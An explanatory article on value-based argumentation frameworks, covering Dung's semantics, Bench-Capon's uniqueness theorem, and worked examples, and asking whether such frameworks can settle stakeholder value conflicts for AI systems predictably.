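# Can Formal Argumentation Settle Value Conflicts Among Stakeholders Predictably?

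## What is a value-based argumentation framework?

A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) is a formal model of a disagreement. It lists the arguments on every side, records which arguments attack which, and labels each argument with the value it promotes, such as equality or safety. Given a person's ranking of the values, one can work out which attacks succeed and which arguments that person should accept. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon introduced the model in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) with moral and legal disputes in mind.

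An AI system could use the same framework when its decisions affect people with different priorities. Those people, together with whoever is responsible for the system, are its stakeholders. A VAF can turn their priorities into a decision through explicit steps that an outsider can check. It is harder to say whether the decision is also predictable, partly because "predictable" can mean several things here.

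Bench-Capon's first example is a disagreement over income tax. One person argues that the government should raise it because that would promote social equality. The other argues that it should not, because society ought to reward enterprise. A year later, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon added that each side accepts that the other's policy would have its claimed effect, and that both think equality and enterprise are good. The disagreement is hard to settle because neither person has made a mistake that the other could point out. They differ only in how they weigh the two goods.

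### Dung's argumentation framework

Bench-Capon built on Dung's earlier *argumentation framework*, which does not include values. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) defines the framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a relation on that set. The relation attacks(A, B) holds when A is an objection to B. The framework leaves out the content of the arguments and records only which ones attack which, so one can draw a whole dispute as points joined by arrows.

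Dung drew his principle for deciding which arguments stand from the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his opening illustration, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that does not recognise it. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither prevails. The first speaker then adds that the second speaker's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. This third argument attacks the second, and if the exchange stops there, nothing answers it. The first speaker's two arguments therefore stand and the reply falls.

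Applying the principle to larger disputes requires a *semantics*, a rule that determines which sets of arguments a person may accept together. Each set the rule allows is an *extension*. A chain of three arguments, in which A attacks B and B attacks C, is enough to show how the definitions build on one another.

A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member. In the chain, {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks the argument. An *admissible* set is conflict-free and defends all its members. The set {C} is not admissible, because B attacks C and nothing in the set attacks B. The set {A} is admissible, because nothing attacks A. A *complete* extension is an admissible set that also contains every argument it defends. The set {A} is not complete, because it defends C by attacking B but does not contain C. Only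 {A, C} is complete.

Three further rules pick among these sets, and they are the standard ones:

- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension. To find it, accept every argument that has no attackers, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and carry on until nothing new comes in. In Dung's notation F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the least set with F(S) = S. For the chain, F(∅) = {A}, F({A}) = {A, C}, and F({A, C}) = {A, C} again, so the process stops.
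- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that one cannot enlarge without making it inadmissible.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

All three agree on the chain, but they differ when attacks form a circle. Dung used the "Nixon diamond", a stock example from the logic of uncertain reasoning. Argument A is that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and argument B is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each argument attacks the other. In *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin use the same pattern of mutual attack, and also a circle of three arguments in which the only admissible set is the empty one.

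| Framework | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks B, B attacks C | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A and B attack each other | empty | {A} and {B} | {A} and {B} |
| A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks A | empty | empty | none exists |

Every framework has a grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. A stable extension may not exist, and Dung's smallest example of this is a single argument that attacks itself.

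When a semantics yields several extensions, a person still has to decide whether to accept a given argument. A *credulous* reasoner accepts an argument that appears in at least one preferred extension, and a *sceptical* reasoner accepts it only if it appears in all of them. The credulous reasoner accepts each of the Nixon arguments, though no extension contains both, and the sceptical reasoner accepts neither. Bench-Capon applies these notions to disputes between people, treating the sceptically accepted arguments as the parties' consensus and a credulously accepted argument as one that somebody can at least defend. Bench-Capon calls a dispute "resoluble" if it has exactly one preferred extension.

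By that standard the tax quarrel is not resoluble. It has the same structure as the Nixon diamond. Grounded semantics allows neither conclusion, and preferred semantics allows either. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Value-based Argumentation* (2021) that preferred semantics gives no reason to choose one over the other. A value-based framework uses values to supply that reason.

### Adding values and a ranking

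A VAF extends the pair (AR, attacks) with a set V of values, a function val that assigns a value to each argument, and a set P of "audiences". An audience in this technical sense is an ordering of the values by importance, so *value ranking* is a plainer name for it. A ranking is *strict* if it orders every pair of values and has no ties. The rule that connects a ranking to the graph is short:

A *defeats* B under a ranking if and only if A attacks B and the ranking does not place val(B) above val(A).

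An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument promotes a more important value than its attacker does. In the tax dispute, if someone ranks equality above enterprise, the attack on the equality argument fails and the attack on the enterprise argument succeeds. That person therefore accepts the argument for raising the tax and rejects the argument against it. Someone who ranks enterprise above equality reaches the opposite conclusion.

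Evaluating a larger dispute starts with deleting every attack that fails under the chosen ranking. The arguments and the remaining attacks form the *defeat graph*, an ordinary Dung framework to which any of the semantics above applies. A ranking can only remove attacks, never create or reverse them. Attacks between arguments with the same value always remain, as do attacks between values that the ranking does not compare. If every argument promotes the same value, the VAF is identical to Dung's framework. At the other extreme, where every argument has its own value, a VAF comes close to a model by Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol that ranks the arguments directly. Bench-Capon expected practical cases to be much closer to the first extreme, with few values and many arguments, and thought that two values would often be enough. He also gave each argument exactly one value, a restriction that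 *Preference-based argumentation* later lifted.

A ranking of values should be able to cancel only some objections. In Bench-Capon's analysis, a practical argument has the form "do this action in these circumstances, because it would promote this good." One may object that the circumstances do not hold or that the action would not have the promised effect. These objections are factual, and dismissing them because one prefers the good in question would be wishful thinking. Only an objection that appeals to a competing good depends on the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon handle factual arguments by assigning them a special value, truth, which every ranking must put at the top.

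A second modelling choice, whether an attack runs one way or both ways, is easier to get wrong. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but Sarah prefers the holiday, so she ignores the attack and keeps her old car. If a modeller records only that attack, Sarah's ranking cancels it and the defeat graph has no arrows left. She then accepts both arguments, even though she cannot afford both the car and the holiday. Letting the two arguments attack each other fixes this, because a strict ranking of their values removes exactly one of the two attacks and one argument is defeated. A one-way attack is suitable when the attacking argument is about a drawback that a person can acknowledge and still accept.

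### What Bench-Capon took from Perelman

The idea that a verdict should depend on who is judging comes from the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman. *The New Rhetoric*, which he wrote with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, studies how people argue when proof is not available. Argumentation aims to win the assent of particular people, so, in their words on University of Notre Dame Press' page for the book, "it is, in its entirety, relative to the audience to be influenced". Perelman's later work, which Bench-Capon quotes repeatedly, applies this idea to courts and other places where people must make decisions. The parties there oppose each other, but "not because they commit some error of logic or calculation".

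This is a claim about rationality as well as persuasion. In *Agreeing to Differ* (2002), Bench-Capon lists the usual explanations for disagreement: one party lacks a fact, cannot follow an inference, or refuses to accept what the other has shown. Information, explanation or goodwill can resolve these disagreements, but some disputes survive all three. For example, British academics say that universities need more money to maintain standards, and the government answers that this would mean higher taxes. The academics recognise this as an objection to their case, but they can rationally deny that it is strong enough to defeat it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a reason to expect such disputes, which they take from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit a single actual world, so one side of a factual dispute is wrong, but decisions concern which of many possible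 futures to bring about, and people may reasonably want different ones.

VAFs descend from the work of Perelman, who was sceptical of mechanical solutions. ICAR's *Values 1*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, reports his view that no "calculus of values" could establish which values come first. In his view, people can only rank conflicting values; they cannot settle the conflict by rejecting one as they would a false statement. A VAF is compatible with both points because it takes the ranking as an input and does not assess whether the ranking is good. For a group of stakeholders, a VAF by itself gives one verdict for each ranking, so the group needs a further procedure to get from several verdicts to a single decision.

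Bench-Capon's concept of an audience is also narrower than Perelman's. In *The New Rhetoric*, a speaker addresses particular people but also considers a "universal audience", an ideal of reasonable listeners that varies with the speaker and the subject. In a VAF, two people who rank values the same way are the same audience, even if they disagree about other things. Perelman's list of what people dispute includes which rule applies, what a value means and how to describe the facts, none of which a ranking captures. Such disagreements have to enter a VAF as additional arguments or as disputes over which value to assign to an argument, and the latter occur before any calculation begins.

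### A worked example: developing a city

In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) illustrate the method with six arguments about a city development project. Arguments a and b promote sustainability (S), c and d promote economics (E), and e and f promote traffic (T). Following Dung's approach, they leave the content of the arguments unspecified. Argument a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c.

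Without values, only the status of f and c can be settled. Nothing attacks f, so it is accepted, and c is rejected because f attacks it. But a attacks d, d attacks b and b attacks a, and this cycle prevents all three from being accepted. Argument e can't be accepted either, because its status depends on a. The only preferred extension is {f}, and there is no stable extension.

Now take a city council that ranks sustainability first, economics second and traffic last, or S > E > T.

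| Attack | Attacker's value against target's value | Result under S > E > T |
|---|---|---|
| a on d | S against E | succeeds |
| a on e | S against T | succeeds |
| b on a | S against S | succeeds |
| c on d | E against E | succeeds |
| d on b | E against S | fails |
| f on c | T against E | fails |

Four attacks remain in the defeat graph, and the circle is gone because its link from d to b was one of the two attacks that failed. Kim and colleagues find the accepted arguments with a labelling procedure. It labels an argument IN once all its remaining attackers are OUT, or if it has none, and OUT as soon as an IN argument attacks it.

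Arguments b, c and f have no attackers left, so all three are IN. Argument b attacks a, and c attacks d, so a and d are OUT. The only attacker of e is a, which is OUT, so e is IN. Every argument now has a label, and the council accepts b, c, e and f.

The calculation takes a minute by hand, and anyone can check it line by line. An advocate of d can see that it lost because c, another economic argument, attacks it, and f, the only argument that could have defeated c, promotes a value the council ranked lower. The accepted set contains both f and c even though f attacks c. This makes sense if f describes extra traffic that would come with following c. If f and c recommended incompatible plans, the graph should also have included an attack from c on f.

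### Three meanings of "predictable"

If the council tells residents that this procedure is predictable, it could be promising any of three largely independent things.

One is *determinacy*, meaning that the same arguments, attacks, value labels and ranking always produce the same answer. Whether this holds depends on the semantics and the shape of the graph. Grounded semantics is determinate on every graph but sometimes accepts nothing, while preferred semantics may return two opposed answers, as it does in the Nixon example. Bench-Capon proved that a VAF has exactly one preferred extension if the ranking is strict and there is no circle of attacks among arguments that share a value. The city example meets both conditions.

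Determinacy, however, means only that a given set of arguments and attacks yields a single answer. Baroni and colleagues describe formal argumentation as a process in which someone first constructs the arguments and attacks, then applies a semantics, and finally draws conclusions. Choosing a semantics settles only the second step, so two modellers who write up the same public meeting differently may reach different answers, even if each gets only one.

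*Stability* is whether small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. The city example is stable under some changes but not others. If the council swaps its top two values (E > S > T), the result is still b, c, e and f. If it swaps the bottom two instead (S > T > E), the attack of f on c succeeds. Then c is OUT, d has no effective attacker left, and the council accepts d in place of c. A new argument can change the output more than a new ranking. Suppose the ranking stays S > E > T, and someone puts forward an argument g that promotes sustainability and attacks b, and nobody answers it. Then b is OUT, a is accepted, and a's attack on e puts e OUT. Adding g has changed the status of three of the six original arguments, although the calculation is as determinate as before.

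The remaining sense is *foreseeability*, or whether stakeholders can tell what the procedure will decide before they commit to it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the word in a related sense, to mean how far people can anticipate important outcomes of an AI system, such as its performance and safety. It contrasts this with explanation. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the important question is whether anyone could have foreseen the failure, which a good explanation afterwards doesn't answer. Citing ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, the paper describes predictability as the property that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the outcome". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) likewise covers robustness, explainability and predictability under separate headings in its discussion of trustworthy AI.

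A defeat graph explains a result very well after the fact. Beforehand, a resident may know her own ranking but not the council's, and she may not know which arguments other people will put forward. Stability helps because she can predict the result without knowing an input exactly, provided the result is the same across everything she considers possible. How much she needs to know depends on the graph and is hard to guess by looking at it. With the six arguments fixed, a resident who knows only that the council puts economics above traffic can predict the entire result, since the council accepts b, c, e and f under all three strict rankings that put economics above traffic. A resident who knows only that the council puts sustainability first cannot tell whether it will accept c or d, even though that sounds like the more important fact.

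## When does a ranking of values give exactly one answer?

The council in the city example got a single answer because its ranking is strict and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that promote the same value. When these two conditions of Bench-Capon's theorem hold, the defeat graph has no cycles, and grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give the same extension.

Bench-Capon first argued for this in 2002 and published a proof for preferred semantics a year later. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne added in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (2007) that the extension is also stable. Bench-Capon and Atkinson note in *Abstract Argumentation and Values* that it is also the grounded extension.

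### The proof

Suppose the defeat graph contained a cycle. Every attack in it succeeds, so no argument's value ranks above its attacker's. As we follow the attacks around the cycle, the rank can therefore stay the same or drop, but never rise. It cannot drop either, because it must return to where it started. A strict ranking gives no two values the same rank, so all the arguments in the cycle share one value, and the theorem rules out such cycles.

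Bench-Capon's proof shows where a cycle breaks. Somewhere on the cycle, an argument with the lowest-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails. In the city example, a strict ranking must put either sustainability or economics above the other. The cycle of a, d and b breaks at d's attack on b if sustainability ranks higher, and at a's attack on d if economics does.

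The rest of the proof uses the labelling procedure that produced the council's answer. On a graph without cycles, the procedure labels every argument IN or OUT. If it left an argument unlabelled, at least one of that argument's attackers would also be unlabelled, because any IN attacker would have made the argument OUT, and if all its attackers were OUT, it would be IN. By the same reasoning, that attacker would have an unlabelled attacker of its own, and so on. Because the number of arguments is finite, following these attackers back would eventually reach the same argument twice, which would mean the graph had a cycle.

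The IN arguments form the grounded extension, because the procedure accepts an argument only if those already accepted defend it. They attack every argument outside the set, so the extension is also stable. Every preferred or stable extension is complete, so it contains the grounded extension, which is the smallest complete one. It cannot contain anything more, because the grounded extension attacks every other argument. The grounded, preferred and stable semantics therefore give the same single extension. This extension is never empty, because a finite graph without cycles has at least one argument that nothing attacks.

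A single extension may still contain arguments that favor different actions, as c and f do in the council's extension. Bench-Capon and colleagues call an accepted argument *effective* if none of the attacks it makes fail, and only effective arguments determine what to do. The council would acknowledge f but act on b, c and e.

### Six rankings of one dispute

The theorem guarantees exactly one answer for the city example, but it does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same after a small change to the ranking. The smallest change to a strict ranking is a swap of two neighbouring values. Kim and colleagues draw the defeat graphs for all six strict rankings of sustainability (S), economics (E) and traffic (T). In the table below, each ranking differs from the next by one such swap, as does the last from the first.

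| Ranking | Accepted | Swap leading to the next row | Attacks it switches | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S > E > T | b, c, e, f | S and E | a on d off, d on b on | none |
| E > S > T | b, c, e, f | S and T | a on e off | none |
| E > T > S | b, c, e, f | E and T | f on c on | a and d replace b and c |
| T > E > S | a, d, e, f | E and S | a on d on, d on b off | b replaces a |
| T > S > E | b, d, e, f | T and S | a on e on | none |
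| S > T > E | b, d, e, f | T and E | f on c off | c replaces d |

Three of the six swaps change the result, and the largest change comes from a single attack. Under T > E > S, the surviving attacks form a chain in which f attacks c, c attacks d, d attacks b, and b attacks a. As a result, f, d and a are accepted, while c and b are rejected. If the council moves economics above traffic, f's attack on c fails, and c, d, b and a all change status. Arguments a and b are about sustainability, which stays last in both rankings, so a resident who cares about them would see little reason to follow a debate about economics and traffic.

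Swapping economics and sustainability always switches the same two attacks, but whether this changes the outcome depends on where traffic ranks. With traffic at the bottom, c defeats d, so it makes no difference whether d could have defeated b. With traffic at the top, f defeats c and d survives, so the choice between a and b depends on whether d's attack on b succeeds. Swapping sustainability and traffic never changes the outcome here, because it affects only a's attack on e, and the council rejects a under every ranking that lets this attack succeed.

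Whether a verdict survives a small change in the ranking depends on the starting ranking. Swapping either pair of adjacent values in E > S > T leaves the verdict unchanged, but either swap in T > E > S changes it.

A policy example by Atkinson and Bench-Capon is just as sensitive. They model a British debate about speed cameras with four values, which are the government's budget, human life, freedom (mainly privacy) and compliance with speed limits. If cameras would make motorists slow down and slower driving would save lives, a government that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, installs the cameras. If it swaps life and freedom, it does nothing, because the privacy objection now defeats the case for cameras and the government can't afford the alternative of educating motorists.

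### Gaps and ties

The proof relies on the ranking comparing every pair of values. Attacks between uncompared values all succeed, so a cycle can survive. Bench-Capon and colleagues warn in a footnote that their result does not hold for incomplete rankings in general. The effect varies a good deal, as the city example shows when the council decides only part of its ranking:

| What the council has decided | What it accepts |
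|---|---|
| E above T, nothing else | b, c, e, f |
| S above E and T, which it has not compared | b, d, e, f |
| T above S and E, which it has not compared | e, f |
| S above T, nothing else | f |

In the first case, one comparison is enough for a full verdict. The defeat graph still contains the cycle of a, d and b, but c resolves the cycle by defeating d from outside it. In the last two cases, the cycle is unresolved, and grounded and preferred semantics leave most of the dispute open.

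The most awkward case is the one where the council ranks sustainability first but leaves economics and traffic unranked. It gets the same complete answer as if it had ranked traffic above economics, because a missing comparison favours the attacker when an attack runs only one way. The council might think it had stayed neutral between economics and traffic when it had in effect chosen traffic, and it could not tell this from the single clear result.

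Ties have the same effect on individual attacks. Someone who thinks equality and enterprise are equally important keeps both attacks in the tax dispute and gets the same result as in Dung's framework. But if every pair of values is either ranked or tied, the proof still works as long as no cycle lies within a group of tied values. With gaps, a cycle can remain even when the ranking puts one of its values above another. Suppose S ranks above E, and T is not comparable with either. A cycle in which S attacks E, E attacks T and T attacks S then keeps all three attacks.

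Definitions differ on whether a ranking must compare every pair of values. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) requires a strict order over all the values. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) and Bench-Capon's original definition allow any consistent, transitive preference relation, even one that leaves some pairs uncompared. Anyone relying on the guarantee should check which definition a system uses.

Incomplete rankings are probably normal among real stakeholders. Bench-Capon and colleagues reject the assumption that people enter a debate with a clear ranking, and they quote Searle's view that ordered preferences are typically a product of practical reasoning. They therefore let a ranking take shape during a dialogue, as people find out which comparisons they need in order to defend the arguments they want to keep. This may describe deliberation well, but it also means that a complete ranking may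 not exist when stakeholders want to predict the outcome.

### Cycles within one value

A ranking of values cannot rank one argument above another if both promote the same value, so it cannot break a cycle of attacks in which every argument promotes the same value. Kim and colleagues exclude these cycles in their definition of a VAF and call the restriction the "Multivalued Cycles Assumption". Bench-Capon's definition excludes the smallest case, an argument that attacks itself.

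Bench-Capon does not regard the assumption as a serious limitation. A cycle with an odd number of arguments, all within one value, is like a paradox, since a person cannot consistently accept any of them. A cycle with an even number is a dilemma, which people should settle before they put forward arguments that depend on it. In his view, a cycle within one value is "a sure indication that the reasoning which gives rise to it is flawed". The remedy is to get more information, because no ranking of the values will help.

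This advice works best for disputed facts. In an example Bench-Capon takes from legal philosophy, a diabetic named Hal loses his insulin, enters Carla's house and takes some of hers. Carla is diabetic too, so one objection is that he endangered her life, which depends on whether she had plenty of insulin. The claims for and against her having plenty attack each other, and both carry the special value for facts, so every ranking of life and property gives two extensions. Hal was justified in only one of them for someone who ranks life above property, but in both for someone who ranks property above life, because the argument that he must compensate Carla then answers the objections about her property and her safety.

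Bench-Capon suggests either settling such facts in advance or letting the person being persuaded choose whichever version suits them. The second option makes sense when a case has to convince a particular sceptic, but not when a decision is for many stakeholders, who could each choose a different version.

The claim that a cycle shows flawed reasoning is less convincing when the cycle comes from two ways of pursuing the same value. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give the example of themselves, Trevor and Katie, travelling to a conference in Paris. The train is more comfortable, the plane is faster, and travelling alone is boring. The arguments "We should both take the train to avoid boredom" and "We should both take the plane to avoid boredom" are incompatible, but both promote the same value and neither contains a mistake.

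Katie ranks comfort first, then avoiding boredom, then speed. She gets one extension, in which both take the train, because the arguments from comfort defeat the case for flying together. Trevor ranks avoiding boredom first, then speed, then comfort. He gets two extensions, one with both on the train and one with both on the plane. Of the six possible rankings, the four that put comfort or speed first give exactly one extension, and the two that put avoiding boredom first give more than one. A cycle of attacks among arguments for the same value prevents a unique answer only when no argument outside the cycle resolves it, which is most likely when that value ranks highest. Stakeholders could therefore face this problem in the cases where they agree most strongly about what matters.

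The speed-camera model has the same structure. Cameras and driver education are rival ways to save lives, so the arguments for them attack each other even though they promote the same value. A tight budget rules out education and leaves a single answer. If the government has enough money to put life above budget, both arguments survive. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then lean towards education because it leaves privacy intact. This is a sensible way to break the deadlock, but it is an extra rule. Stakeholders could foresee its result only if they knew the rule beforehand.

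### Arguments that promote several values

The theorem also assumes that each argument promotes exactly one value. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) adopts this assumption "for the sake of simplicity", but practical proposals often promote several values. A new tram line, for example, might be good for sustainability, economics and traffic.

In *Preference-based argumentation*, Souhila Kaci and Leendert van der Torre show that the usual defeat rule stops working when an argument can promote more than one value. Suppose that one argument promotes the value red, another promotes both red and blue, and they attack each other. One could favour the argument with more values, or compare the best value on each side, but the ranking does not determine which method to use. Kaci and van der Torre instead treat "this value is preferred to that one" as a statement about two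 sets of arguments, and derive a ranking of the individual arguments from it in one of two ways. The optimistic method gives each argument the highest rank that the stated preferences allow, and the pessimistic method gives it the lowest.

The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic methods can change the result. The main example has eight arguments about watching a football match the night before an exam. The stated preferences put health above short-term pleasure, education above enjoyment, and social values above solitary ones. The grounded extension contains five arguments under the optimistic method, including the one for skipping the match to study. It contains only three under the pessimistic method, and none of them settles whether to watch.

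Even a strict ranking with no gaps or ties can lead to a contradiction. For example, suppose the values are ranked v1 > v2 > v3, and argument A1 promotes v1 and v2, A2 promotes v1 and v3, and A3 promotes v2 and v3. On the optimistic reading, preferring v1 to v2 means that some argument for v1 must outrank every argument for v2. A1 promotes both values and cannot outrank itself, so A2 must outrank A1. By the same reasoning, preferring v2 to v3 means A1 must outrank A2, which contradicts the first result. Kaci and van der Torre fall back on treating all three arguments as equal. In their example, A3 attacks both A1 and A2 and they both attack it, so the result is a deadlock between A3 and the other two.

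Modellers can avoid all this by writing a separate argument for each value that an action promotes. The speed-camera model does so, treating saving lives and enforcing the speed limit as two arguments for the same cameras. Each argument then has only one value, so the theorem applies if its other conditions hold. The drawback is that separate arguments never combine their strength. If freedom ranks above both life and compliance, the privacy objection defeats each argument for cameras separately, and it would defeat any number of further arguments from lower-ranked values.

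## Which conclusions hold however the values are ranked?

A strict ranking of the values gives each stakeholder exactly one set of accepted arguments. Stakeholders who rank the values differently may get different sets, but some arguments can appear in all of them. In Bench-Capon's terms, an argument is *objectively accepted* if it is in the set under every strict ranking, *subjectively accepted* if it is in the set under at least one, and *indefensible* if it is in the set under none. "Objectively" here means only that the ranking makes no difference to whether the argument is accepted.

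The six strict rankings in the city example lead to three different verdicts, and Kim and colleagues point out that only arguments e and f belong to all three. The other four arguments are only subjectively accepted. Nothing attacks f, and e is always accepted because b defeats its only attacker, a, whenever a's attack would succeed.

This is probably the most attractive thing a VAF can offer stakeholders, because they can agree on a conclusion without giving up their rankings or even revealing them. The conclusion is also predictable, since a resident who knows the graph but not the council's priorities can still tell that the council will accept e and f. How useful this is depends on how often contested arguments pass the test.

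### Cycles with two values

Without values, a person can accept none of the arguments in a cycle of three. Bench-Capon showed that two values are enough to change this. Suppose two of the arguments promote the value red and the third promotes the value blue. The first red argument attacks the second, the second attacks the blue one, and the blue one attacks the first red one.

Someone who ranks blue above red disregards the second red argument's attack on the blue argument. That is the only attack on the blue argument, so they accept it. Someone who ranks red above blue disregards the blue argument's attack on the first red argument, so the first red argument stands. It defeats the second red argument, because the two share a value, and that removes the blue argument's only attacker. Both people therefore accept the blue argument, whose value differs from that of the other two, but they disagree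 about which red argument to accept.

Testing every ranking becomes impractical as the number of values grows, so a rule based on the shape of the graph is useful. Bench-Capon and Paul Dunne proved one for any cycle with exactly two values. The rule divides the cycle into *chains*, which are unbroken runs of arguments with the same value. If a chain follows a chain of even length, its odd-numbered arguments are objectively accepted and its even-numbered arguments are indefensible. If it follows a chain of odd length, the result depends on the ranking.

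| Cycle, in order of attack | Accepted under both rankings | Accepted under neither |
|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue | blue | none |
| red, blue, red, blue | none | none |
| red, red, red, blue | none | none |
| red, red, blue, blue | first red, first blue | second red, second blue |
| red, red, red, red, blue | blue | none |

The proof extends the one for three arguments. If a chain's own value ranks higher, the attack on its first argument fails. If the preceding chain's value ranks higher, that preceding chain's first argument is accepted, its second is defeated, and the rest alternate. If the preceding chain is even, its last argument is defeated, so the next chain's first argument has no effective attacker, but if it is odd, its last argument is accepted and defeats the next chain's first argument.

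The rule fails with three values. Bench-Capon's counterexample is a cycle of two blue arguments, three red and two green. The first blue argument follows an even chain, yet someone who ranks red above green and green above blue rejects it. (The paper prints this ranking with red and green swapped, but the argument is accepted under that ranking.) The argument is also accepted under the other four rankings, so people who agreed only that blue ranks above green could all accept it.

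Bench-Capon and colleagues call an argument objectively accepted relative to a partial ranking if it is accepted under every strict ranking consistent with the comparisons already made. If the city's residents agree only that sustainability ranks above economics, then b is objectively accepted along with e and f.

Adding values can also destroy agreement. Without values, if A attacks B and B attacks C, everyone accepts C. If A promotes one value while B and C promote another, someone who ranks the second value higher accepts B and therefore rejects C. Bench-Capon and colleagues give an example of an argument that belongs to the only preferred extension when there are no values but becomes indefensible when values are added. It has two attackers with different values, and the defender against each attacker promotes the other attacker's value. Whichever value ranks first, the attacker that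 promotes it survives and defeats the argument.

### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example is the case of Hal, who takes Carla's insulin to save his life. The legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie had both discussed it. Bench-Capon starts with four arguments, a to d below, which form a cycle that alternates between life and property. Someone who puts life first accepts a and c, and someone who puts property first accepts b and d, so they have no accepted arguments in common. He then adds e and f.

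| Argument | Value | Attacks | Life first | Property first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use another's property to save his life | life | d, f | rejected | rejected |
| b: Hal must compensate Carla | property | a, e | accepted | accepted |
| c: Nobody should die because he is too poor to compensate | life | b | rejected | rejected |
| d: Even starvation is no defence against a charge of theft | property | c | accepted | accepted |
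| e: Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | life | a | accepted | rejected |
| f: Nobody may save his own life by endangering another's | life | c | accepted | accepted |

Arguments b, d and f now survive both rankings. Argument b survives because it follows a chain of four arguments about life (e, a, f and c), the case in the last row of the table of cycles. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. Even someone who puts life first has to reject a, Hal's plea of necessity, because e is about life too.

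The agreement depends heavily on e. If Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, e no longer applies. Someone who puts life first then accepts a and c, while someone who puts property first accepts b, d and f, so they again accept no argument in common. Bench-Capon restores the agreement by adding that other diabetics may rely on Carla's stock, and that Hal cannot know whether she has enough. An objectively accepted conclusion holds however the values are ranked, but adding or removing a single argument can still overturn it.

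Which conclusions hold also depends on how finely the modeller divides the values. In a later analysis with twelve arguments, Bench-Capon and colleagues replace life and property with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. A selfish Hal can now rank his own life above Carla's and disregard the danger to her. When both have money, "take the insulin and compensate her" is still defensible for anyone who ranks each person's life above the other's wealth, which excludes only the selfish and the self-sacrificing. When Hal has no money, Coleman thinks he should not take the insulin, while Christie thinks he should. Bench-Capon and colleagues trace this dispute to whose interests one may favour, which the two-value version could not express because it treated both lives as one value.

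### Why agreement needs shared values

Kim and colleagues show that if every argument has its own value, only arguments without attackers are objectively accepted. Suppose y attacks x, and someone ranks y's value first. Every attack on y then comes from an argument with a lower-ranked value and fails, so y is accepted and defeats x. Every argument is subjectively accepted, since anyone who ranks its value first will accept it.

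The same reasoning shows that, in any VAF, an argument can be objectively accepted only if each of its attackers is attacked by an argument with the same value as that attacker. Otherwise, someone who ranks the attacker's value first has no reason to reject the attacker. All the examples above meet this condition. In the city example, b attacks a, and both are about sustainability. In Hal's case, f attacks c and e attacks a, and all four are about life.

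If each stakeholder at a meeting offers only one argument for one favourite value, the meeting will produce no contested conclusion that everyone must accept. Reaching such a conclusion requires objections that a value's own supporters would recognise. Bench-Capon expects practical disputes to involve few values and many arguments, which would make such objections likely.

### Agreeing for different reasons

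People who accept the same argument may not be able to defend it in the same way. Dunne's *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation* illustrates this with the three-argument cycle. Someone who ranks blue first accepts the blue argument outright. Someone who ranks red first needs the first red argument to defend the blue one, but the person who ranks blue first rejects that red argument.

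Dunne therefore proposed a stricter test. A set of arguments is *uncontested* if every member is objectively accepted and the set is admissible in the original graph, before any ranking removes attacks. The members must defend one another against every attack, including those that some people would disregard. In the three-argument cycle, the blue argument fails this test because it cannot defend itself against its attacker without help from another argument.

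Dunne proved that there is always a single largest uncontested set. When the parties have not agreed on any value comparisons in advance, two objectively accepted arguments can never attack each other, because under some ranking the attack would succeed and one of them would be rejected. Combining two uncontested sets therefore creates no conflict, and each set still defends its members against attack, so the combined set is also uncontested.

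The test gives different results in the two main examples. In the city, only f is uncontested. The council can tell every resident that e stands, but it has to give them different reasons, since some think traffic outweighs the objection and others rely on b. In Hal's case, b, d and f pass together, because b counters a, while d and f counter c. People who disagree about life and property could therefore sign the same written justification. A body that has to publish reasons as well as decisions would find this test more useful than objective acceptance alone, although fewer arguments will pass it.

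### Do people accept these arguments?

*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, published in *Argument & Computation*, describes four experiments with 64, 62, 56 and 74 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. None had a background in logic or argumentation theory. The researchers asked the students which arguments attack or defeat others, which values the arguments promote, how important those values are, and which arguments win.

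The third experiment was the cleanest test of objective acceptance. Argument A was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible for the crime. Argument B was that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used to convict him. As the researchers intended, most participants (70%) said that B attacks A, while 18% said that A attacks B. Since nothing attacks B, everyone should accept it, whether they care more about evidence or about legality. But 45% chose only A, 27% chose only B and 14% chose both.

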